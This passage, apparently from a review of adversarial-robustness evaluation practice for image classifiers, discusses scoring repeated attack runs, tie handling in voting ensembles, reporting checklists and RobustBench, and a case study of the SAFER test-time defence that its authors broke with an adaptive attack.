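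Sampling error matters little for the main claim about voting, because a lead of 2.46 points on 10,000 images exceeds even the 1.4-point margin for an unpaired comparison. But all these intervals cover only sampling error, not the error from a weak attack, which has often been ten times as large.

### Repeated runs and ties

Repeating an experiment means different things depending on what changes between runs, and each kind of repetition needs its own treatment.

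When repeated runs of an attack differ only in their random start, an image that fails in any run is not robust, so the evaluator should use the worst result for each image. *ARMOR++* instead uses the majority result from three runs. This reasonably describes an attack's typical performance, but it would overstate a defence's robust accuracy. The paper correctly calculates its intervals from the number of images, avoiding the common mistake of treating three attacks on the same 713 images as 2,139 independent tests.

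If the defence is random, a worst-case score would count errors that happened by chance, so the evaluator should average over many queries of the same attacked image. It also makes sense to attack images that the defence initially misclassified, since a random defence may classify them correctly on the next query. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* did this.

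The variation in results when the members are retrained shows whether the method works reliably or produced one good set of networks. Devvrit and colleagues report only the means of their repeated runs. Without the spread, readers cannot tell whether a one-point difference between two ensembles would remain after retraining.

Ties affect voting ensembles far more than averaging ensembles, whose scores almost never tie exactly. An evaluator should state the tie rule and report how many attacked images ended in a tie that included the true class. Readers can then work out the score under another rule, though only approximately if the attack stopped at the first tie, because a few more steps might have produced a clear error.

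### What to publish

The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues is still the most detailed guide to reporting. It calls for a precise threat model, adaptive attacks, clean accuracy, a curve of attack success against the perturbation limit, and every setting of every attack. Under the checklist, authors who compare defences should also explain why their results differ from earlier ones and check that nobody has since broken the baseline. It lists the per-image worst case only among items for special cases.

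The checklist is, by its own description, "neither necessary nor sufficient". An ineffective defence could satisfy every item, while the adversarial training of Mądry's group, among the strongest defences at the time, did not satisfy them all. The list can also easily become a form to fill in, as in the appendix to a later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), which answers the items one by one. Under the threat model, it describes the defence as having no detector or denoiser but does not specify what the attacker may do. Under adaptive attacks, it lists two standard attacks, PGD and C&W, and one designed for the model.

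RobustBench's organisers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying only on developers' reports, and they mark a result as unverified if the developers have not supplied the model. A separate column gives the lowest accuracy that AutoAttack or any outside evaluation has found. For the leading CIFAR-10 model in 2021, accuracy was 66.58% under AutoAttack, and the lowest found was 66.56%. The Square warning mentioned earlier appears when Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. The discontinuous network by Xiao and colleagues triggered it, and 30 restarts of Square then reduced accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

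An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on outside evaluations, and Croce and colleagues report that it received too few. RobustBench's combination of a standard test with outside results works better, although outsiders may never attack an obscure defence. Plain majority votes do not meet RobustBench's entry conditions, so their developers have to organise outside evaluations themselves.

Releasing the models makes a fair comparison much more likely. Carlini and colleagues mention that rebuilding the defences for a 2018 evaluation took five times as long as attacking them. They ask for the exact networks used in the paper, all the code, and a one-line script that classifies an image with the complete defence. For a voting ensemble, this script should include the rule for handling ties.

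Besides checking the perturbation limit, anyone with the saved adversarial images can feed them to the same members under another combining rule, recount the ties or run a paired test. A table with one row per image and one column per attack takes little space and allows most of these checks without a GPU. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published guidelines specifically for voting ensembles.

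### SAFER, a defence whose authors broke it

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) reports an attack that defeats the paper's own defence, SAFER. SAFER is designed for classifiers that keep adjusting themselves to the images they receive after deployment. It makes four randomly altered copies of each image, for example by blurring it or adding noise, and runs the network on the original and the copies. It drops the version whose internal features agree least with the others, then averages the class probabilities of the rest, giving more weight to those that agree. SAFER uses a weighted average of one network's outputs rather than a majority vote among several networks, but its random alterations also make it difficult to attack.

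In the main experiments, the attacker cannot see the deployed classifier, so they train a surrogate, run 20 steps of PGD on it at 8/255 and submit the resulting images. The table gives the results for paintings from PACS, a dataset of pictures in four styles. Tent is one of the self-adjusting methods that SAFER can wrap.

| Classifier | Unaltered images | Transferred attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 83.72% | 4.98% |
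| Tent with SAFER | 80.06% | 71.74% |
| Adversarially trained network | 47.69% | 47.23% |

Much of this follows good practice. Koziak and Guo stored the attacked images so that they could test every method on the same ones, gave means and standard deviations over three runs, and measured the extra running time. When they replaced PGD with AutoAttack, SAFER's accuracy hardly changed (73.31%, compared with 73.10% in a matching PGD run). But AutoAttack was still attacking the surrogate, so this is little evidence of how SAFER would perform against an attacker who targets it.

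In the supplement, the attacker differentiates through SAFER's random alterations and averages the gradient over one or more draws per step. One draw reduced accuracy to between 13% and 18%, and eight draws reduced it to 6% or 7%, compared with 1% to 2% for Tent alone. The paper reports 80% to 84% accuracy under the earlier, transferred attack, but those figures match the accuracy on unaltered images. The stronger attack therefore reduced accuracy from about 73%.

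The same test removed the apparent advantage of SAFER's combining rule. Averaged over all four styles, SAFER kept 79.83% under the transferred attack, compared with 76.78% for a plain average of the same kinds of altered copies, but the two performed almost identically under the stronger attack.

Koziak and Guo call this "a genuine negative result". Their introduction, experimental section and supplement limit the claim to attackers without access to the model. The abstract and conclusion mention PGD attacks without that restriction, so someone who reads only those parts could expect much more from the defence.

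The comparison with adversarial training is also incomplete. SAFER leads the adversarially trained network by 24 points under the transferred attack, but that attack targeted neither of them, and the stronger test did not include the adversarially trained network. Adversarially trained networks usually keep more than 7% accuracy under a direct attack at this limit. If this one did too, the ranking would reverse.
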